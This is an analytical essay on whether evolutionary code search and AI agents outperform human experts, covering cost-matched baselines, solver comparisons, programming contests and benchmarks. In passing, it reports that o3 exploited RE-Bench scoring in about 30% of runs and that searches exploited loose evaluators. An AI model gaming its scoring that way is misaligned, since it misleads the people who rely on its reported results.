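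The version without evolution is also a weak baseline. Each of its programs comes from a single model reply modifying the same simple starting program, while the winning matrix program took 15 successive mutations. A stronger baseline would have the language model write many whole programs from scratch.

### Repeated sampling for $20

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried this on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Their simplest method sends a language model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Their other method works in rounds of 20 programs. After the first round, the prompt also includes three programs and their scores, chosen at random from those in the previous round that ran successfully. After ten rounds the method starts afresh. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during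 the search, though doing so is the core of evolution.

AlphaEvolve wasn't available to outsiders at the time, so the comparison used ShinkaEvolve as the evolutionary method. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used the same minimal prompt and Gemini 2.5 models. The models' training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared. For ShinkaEvolve, $20 paid for 500 to 800 proposals.

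| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
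| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
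| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Both took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

The column of older records matters more for the claim of beating humans. AlphaEvolve had beaten all nine, but sampling in rounds also beat four of them for $20 each: the uncertainty inequality, the distance ratio, the Heilbronn problem (placing points so that even the smallest triangle between them is large) and the circle packing. Those four records were real and the new results improve on them, but evolutionary search wasn't needed to beat them.

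In all four cases, the answer has a small, fixed size, from 3 numbers for the uncertainty inequality to 78 for the circles. In the other five, the answer can be any size because it is, for example, a function with any number of steps or a set with any number of members. On those five, sampling in rounds fell short of both AlphaEvolve and the older record.

The gap is widest for the kissing number, where sampling found 438 spheres and AlphaEvolve found 593. This fits Google's ablation, in which the version without evolution did worse on the same problem. But ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution and reached only 402, so evolution alone can't explain AlphaEvolve's success. Other possible reasons are a much larger budget, expert advice, and AlphaEvolve's practice of passing the best arrangement so far to each new program.

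One weakness of the comparison is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, and a second run could have changed several rows. They had no obvious bias against ShinkaEvolve, since Risi, a coauthor, works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there. They even adjusted some of its settings because it couldn't compete with the baselines on the default ones.

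The language models differ too. The May 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0, so a newer model may now reach in one step what an older one needed many rounds of evolution to find. Consistent with this, *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) reports that more advanced models had consistently better average results over 60 runs on the Heilbronn problem.

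Evidence suggests that the design of the search also matters. In the tests with GPT-5 in *AdaEvolve*, three open systems with fixed search rules often stalled early on the Heilbronn and distance problems, while a search that adapted its own settings kept improving. Random sampling in rounds had matched AlphaEvolve on these problems. The difference may come from the number of attempts, because a long run in *AdaEvolve* is 150 calls to the language model. Careful selection probably helps more with a hundred attempts than with many hundreds.

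The baselines were also competitive outside mathematics. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sampling in rounds beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, on six, but independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. These tasks involve many small details of data and software, and both baselines needed an extra step in which the language model repaired crashed programs.

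On another task, the methods designed procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with several calls to a small language model. Every search, including independent sampling, chose procedures that did worse on new questions than the simple human-designed rule of asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The evaluator used only about 90 answers per procedure, so luck decided much of the ranking. The human-designed rule was no longer ahead once the team tested the leading candidates more thoroughly.

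### Hints and problem statements

ShinkaEvolve's own prompt for the circle problem includes the best known total, a suggestion to use larger circles in the middle, and the name of an optimisation routine to use. Gideoni and colleagues got ShinkaEvolve's best published result in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, four successes would split three to one in favour of ShinkaEvolve's prompt about one time in five even if the prompts made no difference.

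The same hints made both baselines worse. Independent sampling dropped from 2.632 to 2.626, and sampling in rounds dropped from 2.6359 to 2.621. The team suspects that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent mistakes their system tends to make. When each system has its own prompt, a comparison therefore partly tests the prompts.

Georgiev and colleagues saw a larger effect in their experiment with Nikodym sets, although they describe only one attempt with the hint and one without. In another test, they gave AlphaEvolve hints from a research paper with a complicated construction. AlphaEvolve took a few hundred iterations to reproduce the construction in code and improved on it slightly for small primes. In that case, the search did the laborious work of implementing and refining an idea that came from experts.

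How people state a problem can matter even more than hints. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The aim is to find a function that makes a certain product as small as possible. The older record and AlphaEvolve's result both came from functions built from four terms of a standard series, so the search only had to choose a few numbers. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method in the $20 comparison did the same.

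Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical problems. All the methods, including plain sampling, reached 0.3482. Changing the problem statement lowered the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as searching under the old statement had. Conversely, when the team limited the radius of the circles in the packing problem to 0.1, every method got stuck at exactly the same total, 2.514.

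People made these changes, as they usually do. Novikov and colleagues say the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. "AlphaEvolve beat the human record" describes the final number accurately but leaves out this human help.

### Conventional solvers on the same geometry

Many of the geometry problems don't need a language model at all. Packing 26 circles into a unit square, for instance, means choosing a centre (x, y) and a radius r for each circle:

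maximise r_1 + r_2 + … + r_26

subject to (x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)² for every pair of circles,

and r_i ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i, r_i ≤ y_i ≤ 1 − r_i for every circle.

The first condition keeps the circles from overlapping, and the others keep them inside the square. With 78 unknowns and 325 pairs of circles, this is a standard nonlinear optimisation problem, for which general-purpose software exists. A global solver divides the possible values into regions and calculates a limit on how good a solution in each region could be. It discards any region whose limit is worse than the best solution found so far. If it discards everything else, it has proved that its solution is the best possible. Evolutionary code search can't prove this. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) describes how much this software has improved over the past decade.

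In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) applied off-the-shelf solvers to several of AlphaEvolve's problems. The solvers included the commercial FICO Xpress and the academic SCIP, according to *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026). *HeurEvo* (2026), which reuses the same formulations, explains that the problems covered packing circles in a square or a rectangle, packing hexagons inside a larger hexagon, and the distance ratio.

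The table shows the side length of the smallest outer hexagon found for a given number of unit hexagons, as Kravatskiy and colleagues report it. Their system, ImprovEvolve, is in the last column.

| Hexagons | Earlier human record | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | ImprovEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9434 | 3.9301 | 3.9249 | 3.9245 |
| 12 | 4.0000 | 3.9419 | 3.9417 | 3.9416 |
| 14 | 4.2724 | – | 4.2690 | 4.2724 |
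| 15 | 4.4541 | – | 4.4477 | 4.4473 |
| 16 | 4.5363 | – | 4.5279 | 4.5275 |

For 11 hexagons, the solvers improved on the human record by 0.0185, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.0133. They also improved on human records at several sizes for which the table has no AlphaEvolve result. The older packings were therefore easier to beat than their status as records would suggest, and apparently nobody had formulated these problems for a modern solver and run it on them at length.

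The German research campus MODAL says its team used FICO Xpress to beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing and distance ratios within weeks of Google's announcement. FICO sells Xpress, and two of the five people who wrote the solver paper have FICO addresses. This connection matters little for the individual results, because anyone with the coordinates can check a packing, but it could have influenced which problems the paper presents.

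The solver team had one advantage over AlphaEvolve. Google had just shown that these records could be improved, so the team knew which problems were worth trying. Solvers also need a compact mathematical model, and they don't suit every problem that a program can score. When such a model exists, it is easy to adapt. In an article published by INFORMS (2026), a society for operations research, the solver team explains that switching from a square to a rectangle of fixed perimeter takes one more variable and one more constraint.

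ImprovEvolve later beat some of the solvers' results. Its language model writes three functions: one creates an arrangement, one improves it, and one disturbs it. A fixed, human-designed routine then alternates between disturbing and improving. With the same evolutionary settings and time limits, this worked substantially better than evolving a whole program at once. The code that evolved on 11 hexagons also set records for 12, 15 and 16. Small changes by an expert added records for 14, 17 and 23, though a more precise figure shows that the result for 14 only matches the solvers'. Evolution, a classical optimisation method and the people who combined the two all contributed to these results.

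### What changes during a run

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four open search systems, not including AlphaEvolve, on 16 mathematical and programming tasks with five language models. Each run had 100 iterations. They used a language model to sort every edit into nine types, and people checked a sample of 200.

The most common type of edit was a change to numerical settings, but it wasn't the type most likely to help. Edits that brought in an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds of raising the score, although there were only 104 of them and the automatic sorting was unreliable for this type. Changes to a program's overall structure had 1.55 times the odds. About 30% of the lines that the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming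 tasks, so most of the budget went into branches that didn't lead to it.

The most informative test replaced the later part of the evolutionary search with ordinary tuning. The team took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and asked a language model once which numbers in each program were worth adjusting. The model chose a median of six. The team then tuned those numbers using 24 trials of Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier trials to choose the next settings. For 13 of the 15 programs for which the team reports this comparison, the tuned version matched or beat the best program of the whole run. In one run on a Heilbronn problem, evolution ended at a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program raised its score to 0.886.

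Evolution still contributed, because it produced the programs that the team tuned. But the result suggests that a short evolutionary search uses many of its later calls for work that a cheaper tool does better. It also affects what counts as a fair human baseline. If an evolved program beats an expert's, part of the gain may come from better-chosen numbers, and the expert's program might have caught up after the same automatic tuning. Better-chosen numbers can't fully explain the gain from Google's scheduling rule, because its published formula contains no tuned constants.

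The team also tested whether breakthroughs were luck. For each of 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, they sent the same prompt to a language model ten more times. The new programs usually ran, were almost never identical to the original, and reached a median of 76% of its score. Pelleriti and colleagues call the gain broadly reproducible. That is generous for mathematical records, because a packing 1% worse than the best is of no interest and the typical repeat missed the breakthrough. The evidence isn't entirely independent of the solver study, since Sebastian Pokutta is an author of both.

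### The study of 67 problems

The broadest test of AlphaEvolve itself is the November 2025 study by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues. According to its abstract, which gives no exact counts, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. Some of the problems were already solved, so on those AlphaEvolve could at best match the known solution.

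The work on Kakeya sets illustrates what an improvement can mean. A Kakeya set in a finite geometry contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. In three dimensions, for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms plus an unspecified error of at most a constant times p. For p = 101, the new formula gives 266,501 points, and the terms that AlphaEvolve improved are a tiny part of that. The result is new and completely certain, because Google's Deep Think system found a proof and AlphaProof turned one such proof into a form that a computer can check. But it refines a construction that people already had.

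In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was even closer to earlier work. Apart from a three-dimensional slice, it was the same as a set in the literature after a simple change of variables. The team hadn't given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that set, though the language model could have been trained on it. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction, which people simplified by hand into a better one that improved on the previous record.

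Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had spent enough time on. They don't think it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea. The solver results support this view. When a construction was already within reach, beating the human record mostly means doing work that people had left undone, which is useful but isn't evidence of greater mathematical ability.

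The study also shows how quickly "the human record" can change. For the second autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve raised the bound to 0.8962 in May 2025. Later that year, two researchers made a much larger improvement, to 0.94136. The version of AlphaEvolve in the 67-problem study then reached 0.96102 with a function of 50,000 steps. In 2026, Kravatskiy and colleagues started from that function and reached 0.96258 using an evolved program that an expert had edited.

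The search also exploited loose evaluators in this study. Some functions dipped below zero between test points, and Georgiev and colleagues mention other cases in which the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model and the search exploited that model's mistakes. In mathematics, such a loophole wastes computing time but needn't produce a false record, because a stricter program can check the final object separately. This kind of check is harder for a kernel or a scheduling rule, because its score is itself a measurement.

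### Unpublished failures, hours and costs

Novikov and colleagues report matches on about 75% of their more than 50 problems and improvements on about 20%, but Davis objected that Google had described only the 13 problems with improvements. The accompanying website left out the others "to avoid clutter". Readers couldn't tell, for example, whether the team had tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions or had also tried many other dimensions without success.

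The percentages are ambiguous. Thirteen is 20% of 65, so either there were about 65 problems or the figure counts something else, such as different sizes of the same problem. Davis reads the 75% as including the improvements, which would mean AlphaEvolve fell short on a quarter of the problems. The white paper's wording suggests the two groups are separate, in which case it fell short on only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues believe that many of the matched constructions are already optimal. If so, the success rate on problems that still had room for improvement would be higher than 20%.

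A record, such as an arrangement of 593 spheres, is valid even if the team failed on many other problems and didn't report them. But unreported failures make it harder to judge how often the system beats people, and so what a user should expect on a new problem.

Davis also asked how strong the human competition had been. The previous kissing number record in 11 dimensions, 592, came from a 26-page general study of symmetric arrangements that gives this case one paragraph. Its author wasn't trying to fit in one more sphere, whereas AlphaEvolve was.

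In the November study, Georgiev and colleagues address the complaint about failures well. They describe every problem on their expanded list, including those they tried only briefly, and say where AlphaEvolve fell short. They also announced a public collection of problems, with accompanying code. Google has published nothing similar for its engineering work.

Davis also asked for the human time, the number of attempts and the computing behind each result. The study provides only part of this. It gives an average set-up time of a few hours, which leaves out the years of expertise behind a good hint. On one autocorrelation problem, the team carefully measured the effect of computing power, with between 10 and 100 runs at each setting. With 20 parallel processes instead of 2, the search beat the old record much sooner but took more calls to the language model in total.

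A few dollars were enough for that easy problem, but there are no comparable totals for the headline results. *EvoX* (2026), a paper on another open system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of seven mathematical tasks within 100 iterations, but notes that costs can't be compared directly because Google hasn't published AlphaEvolve's number of iterations. So it is also unclear whether AlphaEvolve beats the $20 baselines on the harder problems because its search is better or because it ran longer. Gideoni and colleagues think their findings probably hold at larger budgets, citing a May 2026 paper on formal proofs by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Now that customers can run AlphaEvolve, the kissing problem would be a good place to test whether its search is better, using the same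 model, prompt and budget for every method.

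## Timed comparisons with human experts

The controlled comparisons tested several search methods on the same problem with the same budget, but included no people. A fair comparison between a search and an engineer would give both the same task, evaluator, tools and hours. The nearest case so far is Google's contest on dividing a model among chips, in which AlphaEvolve's solution would have placed fourth among 20 teams.

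AlphaEvolve took part in none of the trials below, and most of the systems that did aren't evolutionary, though ShinkaEvolve is. Sakana AI's contest entrant, ALE-Agent, comes close because it writes many programs in parallel, keeps the best and builds on what it learned from them. TTT-Discover also reuses its best programs, but it retrains the language model during the search too. The systems that METR, OpenAI and Anthropic tested are better described as agents, meaning language models that write code, run it and try again. The agents' results show how well AI does under time limits, which is only indirect evidence about evolutionary search.

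### RE-Bench and the effect of more time

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) is the most careful of these trials, though its AI results are now old. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as speeding up a training script or writing a fast kernel. The experts were professional contacts of METR, applicants for research jobs and graduate students.

Each task came with working but poor code, which scored 0. METR's strong reference solution scored 1, and higher scores were possible. In 82% of the eight-hour attempts, the expert improved on the starting code, and in 24% the expert matched or beat the reference.

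METR then compared people and agents at equal total time, counting only each side's best result. A 32-hour budget covered four separate eight-hour attempts by people, while an agent could split it into dozens of short runs.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | the experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | the experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

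The agents did far better than people when given two hours, but worse when given 32. People probably spent much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code, while the agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast. The 32-hour figure for people combines the work of four people working separately, so it doesn't show what one person could do by building on the same code for four days.

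The agents did best on the kernel task, where as early as 2024 one of them wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did. But the experts had only one working day, so the result is weak evidence of how agents compare with specialists who spend months on one kernel, like those who developed Google's old block-size heuristic.

METR paid its experts about $1,855 on average, and an eight-hour agent run cost about $123. The scores at eight hours were close, so the agents reached a similar result for about a fifteenth of the cost. The costs can't be compared this way at 32 hours, because the agents never reached the experts' score.

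Newer models have done much better on METR's wider set of tasks, which includes those from RE-Bench. METR now reports a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces it from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only say "at least" 16 hours, because its tasks were too short for the model. The 2024 crossover, somewhere between two and eight hours, doesn't describe these models. But a time horizon is based on whether models pass tasks, so it can't replace a new comparison of people's and agents' scores at 8 and 32 hours.

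Higher scores on the old tasks also need checking, because METR found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs.

### Live optimisation contests

RE-Bench had about ten human attempts per task, whereas an open contest can have hundreds. The AtCoder Heuristic Contests, run by a Japanese programming site, each set one optimisation problem, such as planning routes or factory production. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so the site ranks programs by score. The contests last from four hours to two weeks.

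Heuristic programming contests are well suited to comparison with evolutionary code search, because the contestants and the search work with the same kind of automatic score. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), standings during the contest are provisional and the final ranking uses held-out inputs, which is a good safeguard.

The table lists live entries by AI systems. The last two rows are from a different kind of contest, in which programs must solve problems exactly.

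| Contest | AI system | Result | Human field | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 47, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 21st | over 1,000 | 4 hours | – |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | 12 finalists | 10 hours | – |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 58, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st | 804 | 4 hours | $1,300 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 12 finalists | 2 days | – |
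| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 12 finalists | 7 hours | – |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2026 | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | above the top contestant | school students | contest limits | – |

ALE-Agent's win in December is the most relevant result for evolutionary code search. Contestants had to plan the production of machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. According to Sakana AI, the agent submitted its first program after two hours and immediately took the lead. It then traded the lead with a contestant called yosupo before leading for the last hour and a half. It spent $1,300 on 4,773 calls to the language models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaging about 20 a minute over the contest.

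ALE-Agent's final program first built a rough plan and then improved it through random changes, as the organisers had expected good entries to do. It added a rule that gave machines a value before they had started working, and it could rebuild large parts of a plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and is one of the world's top players, had expected the problem to be hard for language models. He was impressed by the random-change stage but thought people were still better at building the first plan. He thought the agent's advantage was that it could try so many things.

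ALE-Agent won narrowly, scoring 848.4 million points to yosupo's 847.7 million, a difference of 0.08%. The top five people were all within 0.3% of one another, so ALE-Agent was only very slightly ahead of several excellent programmers.

The win was also the agent's best result. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that it had earlier placed between 8th and 53rd. That range includes the 21st place in May that Sakana AI reported in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. AtCoder's rating method, applied to the agent's whole record, would have ranked it 66th among active users. That rank is excellent for a program, and it is a better guide to the agent's usual level in 2025 than the one win.

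OpenAI's model led for much of the 2025 final, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. He won by about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). As in RE-Bench, the human gained more from the later hours. But Psyho was an unusually strong opponent, and the model beat the 11 other finalists.

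The 2026 final lasted two days, which should have favoured people if that pattern still held. The organisers had also chosen a problem meant to favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and absorbers on a 20×20 grid to produce 100 required levels of brightness, and could change the parts at most 200 times. A person briefly took the lead on the second day, 안 reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* for the Korean broadcaster SBS. OpenAI's system then finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score.

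How much better a score seven times as high is depends on the scoring formula, since a steep formula can turn a small gain in accuracy into a large gain in points. Psyho's estimate is easier to interpret. He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the score, though he stressed that this was very uncertain. By his guess, the machine did in two days what might take excellent programmers a week.

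AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, presumably so that people could sleep. If OpenAI's system kept computing through the night, it had up to ten more hours to work than a contestant who slept.

OpenAI sponsored both finals, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* and its report on the following year's event. The sponsorship matters less than it usually would, because AtCoder ran the tests and the human contestants had strong reasons to win. First prize in 2026 was 1,000,000 yen, plus 600,000 if the winner also beat the AI. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI researcher describes the system for the algorithm final as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of software around it to use more computing. He didn't say how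 much computing it used, which is a bigger problem than the sponsorship because nobody outside OpenAI can work out what the win cost.

The algorithm final is less relevant here because a program either solves such a problem or fails, so an evolutionary search doesn't get the partial scores it needs. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

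Nvidia's entry in the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, is more informative about the value of a search loop. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best student. The system worked under the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It uses a method called GenCorrect, which repeatedly writes varied solutions, tests them and refines them. On the previous year's problems, GenCorrect raised a smaller model's score from 291 to 468, above the gold-medal line of 438.3. That 177-point gain was close to the 161 points the same model had gained from extra training.

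### Entering a contest after it has closed

Later systems can be compared with the rankings from a finished contest. Sakana AI and AtCoder used past contests to build a benchmark, *ALE-Bench* (2025), in which an agent can run tests and view its solutions while it works, as a contestant would. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, the benchmark replays 40 past contests and converts each score into a rating comparable with those of human contestants.

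TTT-Discover has the strongest published results of this kind. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) start with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and keep training it on the one problem being solved. Each run generates 25,600 programs in 50 rounds of 512, and costs about $500 for using and training the model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the model's average score. But a record needs only one excellent program, so TTT-Discover gives extra weight to the best attempts. If R is an attempt's score, its weight is

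w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group),

where a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2, and β is 2. The three ordinary attempts get a weight of 0.38 each and the best gets 2.84. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the best one and less likely to write programs like the other three.

The system also has to pick which earlier program to build on, as an evolutionary search does. It gives program s the priority

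Q + c · P · √(1 + T) / (1 + n).

Q is the best score among programs built directly on s, P is higher for programs that rank higher, T is the number of expansions so far, and n is the number of times the system has expanded s or its descendants. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as n grows, so the search eventually turns to programs it has expanded less often.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues entered two past contests held by GPU MODE, an online community of kernel programmers. One was for TriMul, a kernel used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The table gives running times in microseconds.

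| Chip | Best person | Second-best person | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,532 | 4,919 | 2,198 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371 | 2,368 | 1,161 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,039 | 2,362 | 914 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 5,165 | 1,556 |

(The second row of people follows the leaderboard's order. When the team timed the B200 kernels again, the third-placed entry took 1,931 and was faster than the second.)

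The new kernel was the fastest on every chip, even though the search had timed its candidates only on H100s. The team claims an improvement of more than 15% on every chip, but on the B200 the running time fell by 12%. The organisers reviewed the kernel and found that it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better. They also warned that it stores some values in a less precise format. The contest allowed this, but it could cause numerical problems in a full program.

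The human times suggest a reason for the large gains. On three of the four chips, the best person was far ahead of the second. With a gap that wide, people had probably not found most of the available improvements, so the fastest result among them isn't necessarily close to the fastest possible.

The other contest, for an attention kernel on the AMD chip, was much closer. The four best human entries were within about 7% of one another, and TTT-Discover finished at most about 1% behind the leader, with no statistically significant win. The search was handicapped because the team couldn't get enough AMD chips and timed its candidates on Nvidia H200s instead. Its best kernels also relied mainly on PyTorch's compiler. Two contests are too few to establish that the strength of the human competitors explains the different results, but this result fits K-Search's failure to catch up with the expert-written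 FlashInfer library.

The team tested the two parts of the method, training and reuse of earlier programs, by removing one or both and recording the best TriMul kernel time on an H100. The times are in microseconds and come from the team's own evaluator, so they differ slightly from the leaderboard's.

| | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
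| Model trains during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone hardly reduced the time. Reusing earlier programs with a fixed model, the core of evolutionary search, cut it by more than half. If the two evaluators agree closely, that version would have beaten everyone except the best person. Only the version that combined training and reuse beat the best person. The team reports one result for each version and no OpenEvolve run on this task, so a well-tuned evolutionary system might do better than 2,061.

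Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried two past AtCoder contests. On the December contest that ALE-Agent had won, their program scored slightly higher than ALE-Agent's. The model they used had been released months before that contest, so it can't have learned the solutions in its original training. The other contest involved drawing a fishing net around points on a map. Their program scored 567,062, which was 0.01% higher than the best person's 566,997. ShinkaEvolve had earlier scored 558,026, enough for second place.

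Both systems started the fishing problem with a program from ALE-Agent that would already have placed fifth. The human contestants had no such starting point and had to finish before the contest closed. "Would have placed first" is therefore accurate about the score but leaves out the different conditions the contestants worked under.

Old rankings also get easier to beat, because the human scores never change while the systems improve. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), for example, reuses the TriMul kernel and the December contest. It trains a small model to suggest ideas and has a larger, fixed model write the code, with 3,840 attempts per run instead of 25,600. Reusing these tasks is a good way to compare search methods, but it gives no new information about people, who might also do better today with another try.

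### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest reported lead over a person in machine-learning engineering comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, much as an evolutionary search would, though Anthropic doesn't describe a population of programs.

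| | Speedup over the starting code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3 times |
| Skilled person, after 4 to 8 hours | about 4 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52 times |

Anthropic calls this part of research "superhuman". The improvement from one model to the other is large, and the comparison is sound because both started from the same code. Anthropic rightly cautions in a footnote that the size of a speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

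The human figure is much weaker. Anthropic doesn't identify the people, give their number or describe their experience with this kind of code. Anthropic says a skilled researcher "would need" four to eight hours, which could equally be an estimate or the result of a timed trial. It also isn't clear what tools the person would have or how long Claude worked.

The figure also doesn't show where a person would stop. A person who gets a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours is doubling the speed every two to four hours. At that pace, reaching 52 times, or 5.7 doublings, would take 11 to 23 hours. It could take much longer, because the easy improvements come first. It could also take less time if one good idea, such as moving the slow part to faster library code, brings most of the gain. Only a record of people working for several days could show how long it takes. So the test supports the claim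 that Claude is now much faster than a skilled person at this task, but it doesn't show that people can't reach the same speedup.

### How to design a fair trial

The human baselines differ in ways that make the results hard to put on one scale.

| | RE-Bench | AtCoder contests | Kernel leaderboards | Anthropic's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61 recruited experts | open entry, or 12 qualified finalists | volunteers | "skilled" researcher |
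| Incentive | pay | ranking; prizes in the finals | ranking | – |
| Knowledge of the problem | new to them | new to them | time to study it | – |
| What counts | best of several attempts | final entry | fastest kernel | about 4 times as fast |
| Cost of the AI's work | about $123 for 8 hours | $1,300 in December 2025 | about $500, plus timing | – |

Who is recruited affects the result most. Hundreds of contestants include some extraordinary ones, so beating the best of them is much harder than beating the average of 61 experts. But a kernel engineer who has worked on one chip for years may place badly at AtCoder and still be the right person to test against AlphaEvolve on that chip. A trial of Google's kernel claim should therefore recruit people who have published or shipped fast code for the same hardware, and pay them partly by the speedup they achieve.

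Familiarity with the task is harder to equalise. A language model may have read the programming manual in training, and the people who write its prompt usually know the problem well. Giving the engineers a few days with the code before timing starts would partly offset this. Whoever runs the trial should also count the hours people spend preparing the evaluator and prompt for the search.

The number of runs matters because a search can be repeated. If one run has a 30% chance of beating an engineer, the best of five runs has an 83% chance. The organisers should fix the number of runs in advance and publish all of them. The number of engineers matters too. If a search is no better than a typical member of a group of n engineers, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating them all in a single trial. That chance is one in five with four engineers and one in 20 with 19.

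Recording each side's best score after 2, 8, 32 and perhaps 100 hours would show where the two curves cross, which a single deadline can't show. It would also let the organisers compare costs at equal results. They could pick a target, such as a kernel 20% faster than the old one on unseen input shapes, and report the money and working hours each side needed to reach it, or that it never did.

None of these trials included engineers who use the search themselves. Akiba (2025) describes how his team of programmers wrote a solution for the ICFP Programming Contest, used ShinkaEvolve to make the code faster, and finished first. Companies that buy access to AlphaEvolve will mostly work this way. A trial could compare engineers working alone, the search running alone, and engineers using the search, all with the same hours and computing budget. A company deciding whether to pay for the tool would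 learn most from the difference between engineers working alone and engineers using the search.

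## Whether these wins amount to matching ML researchers

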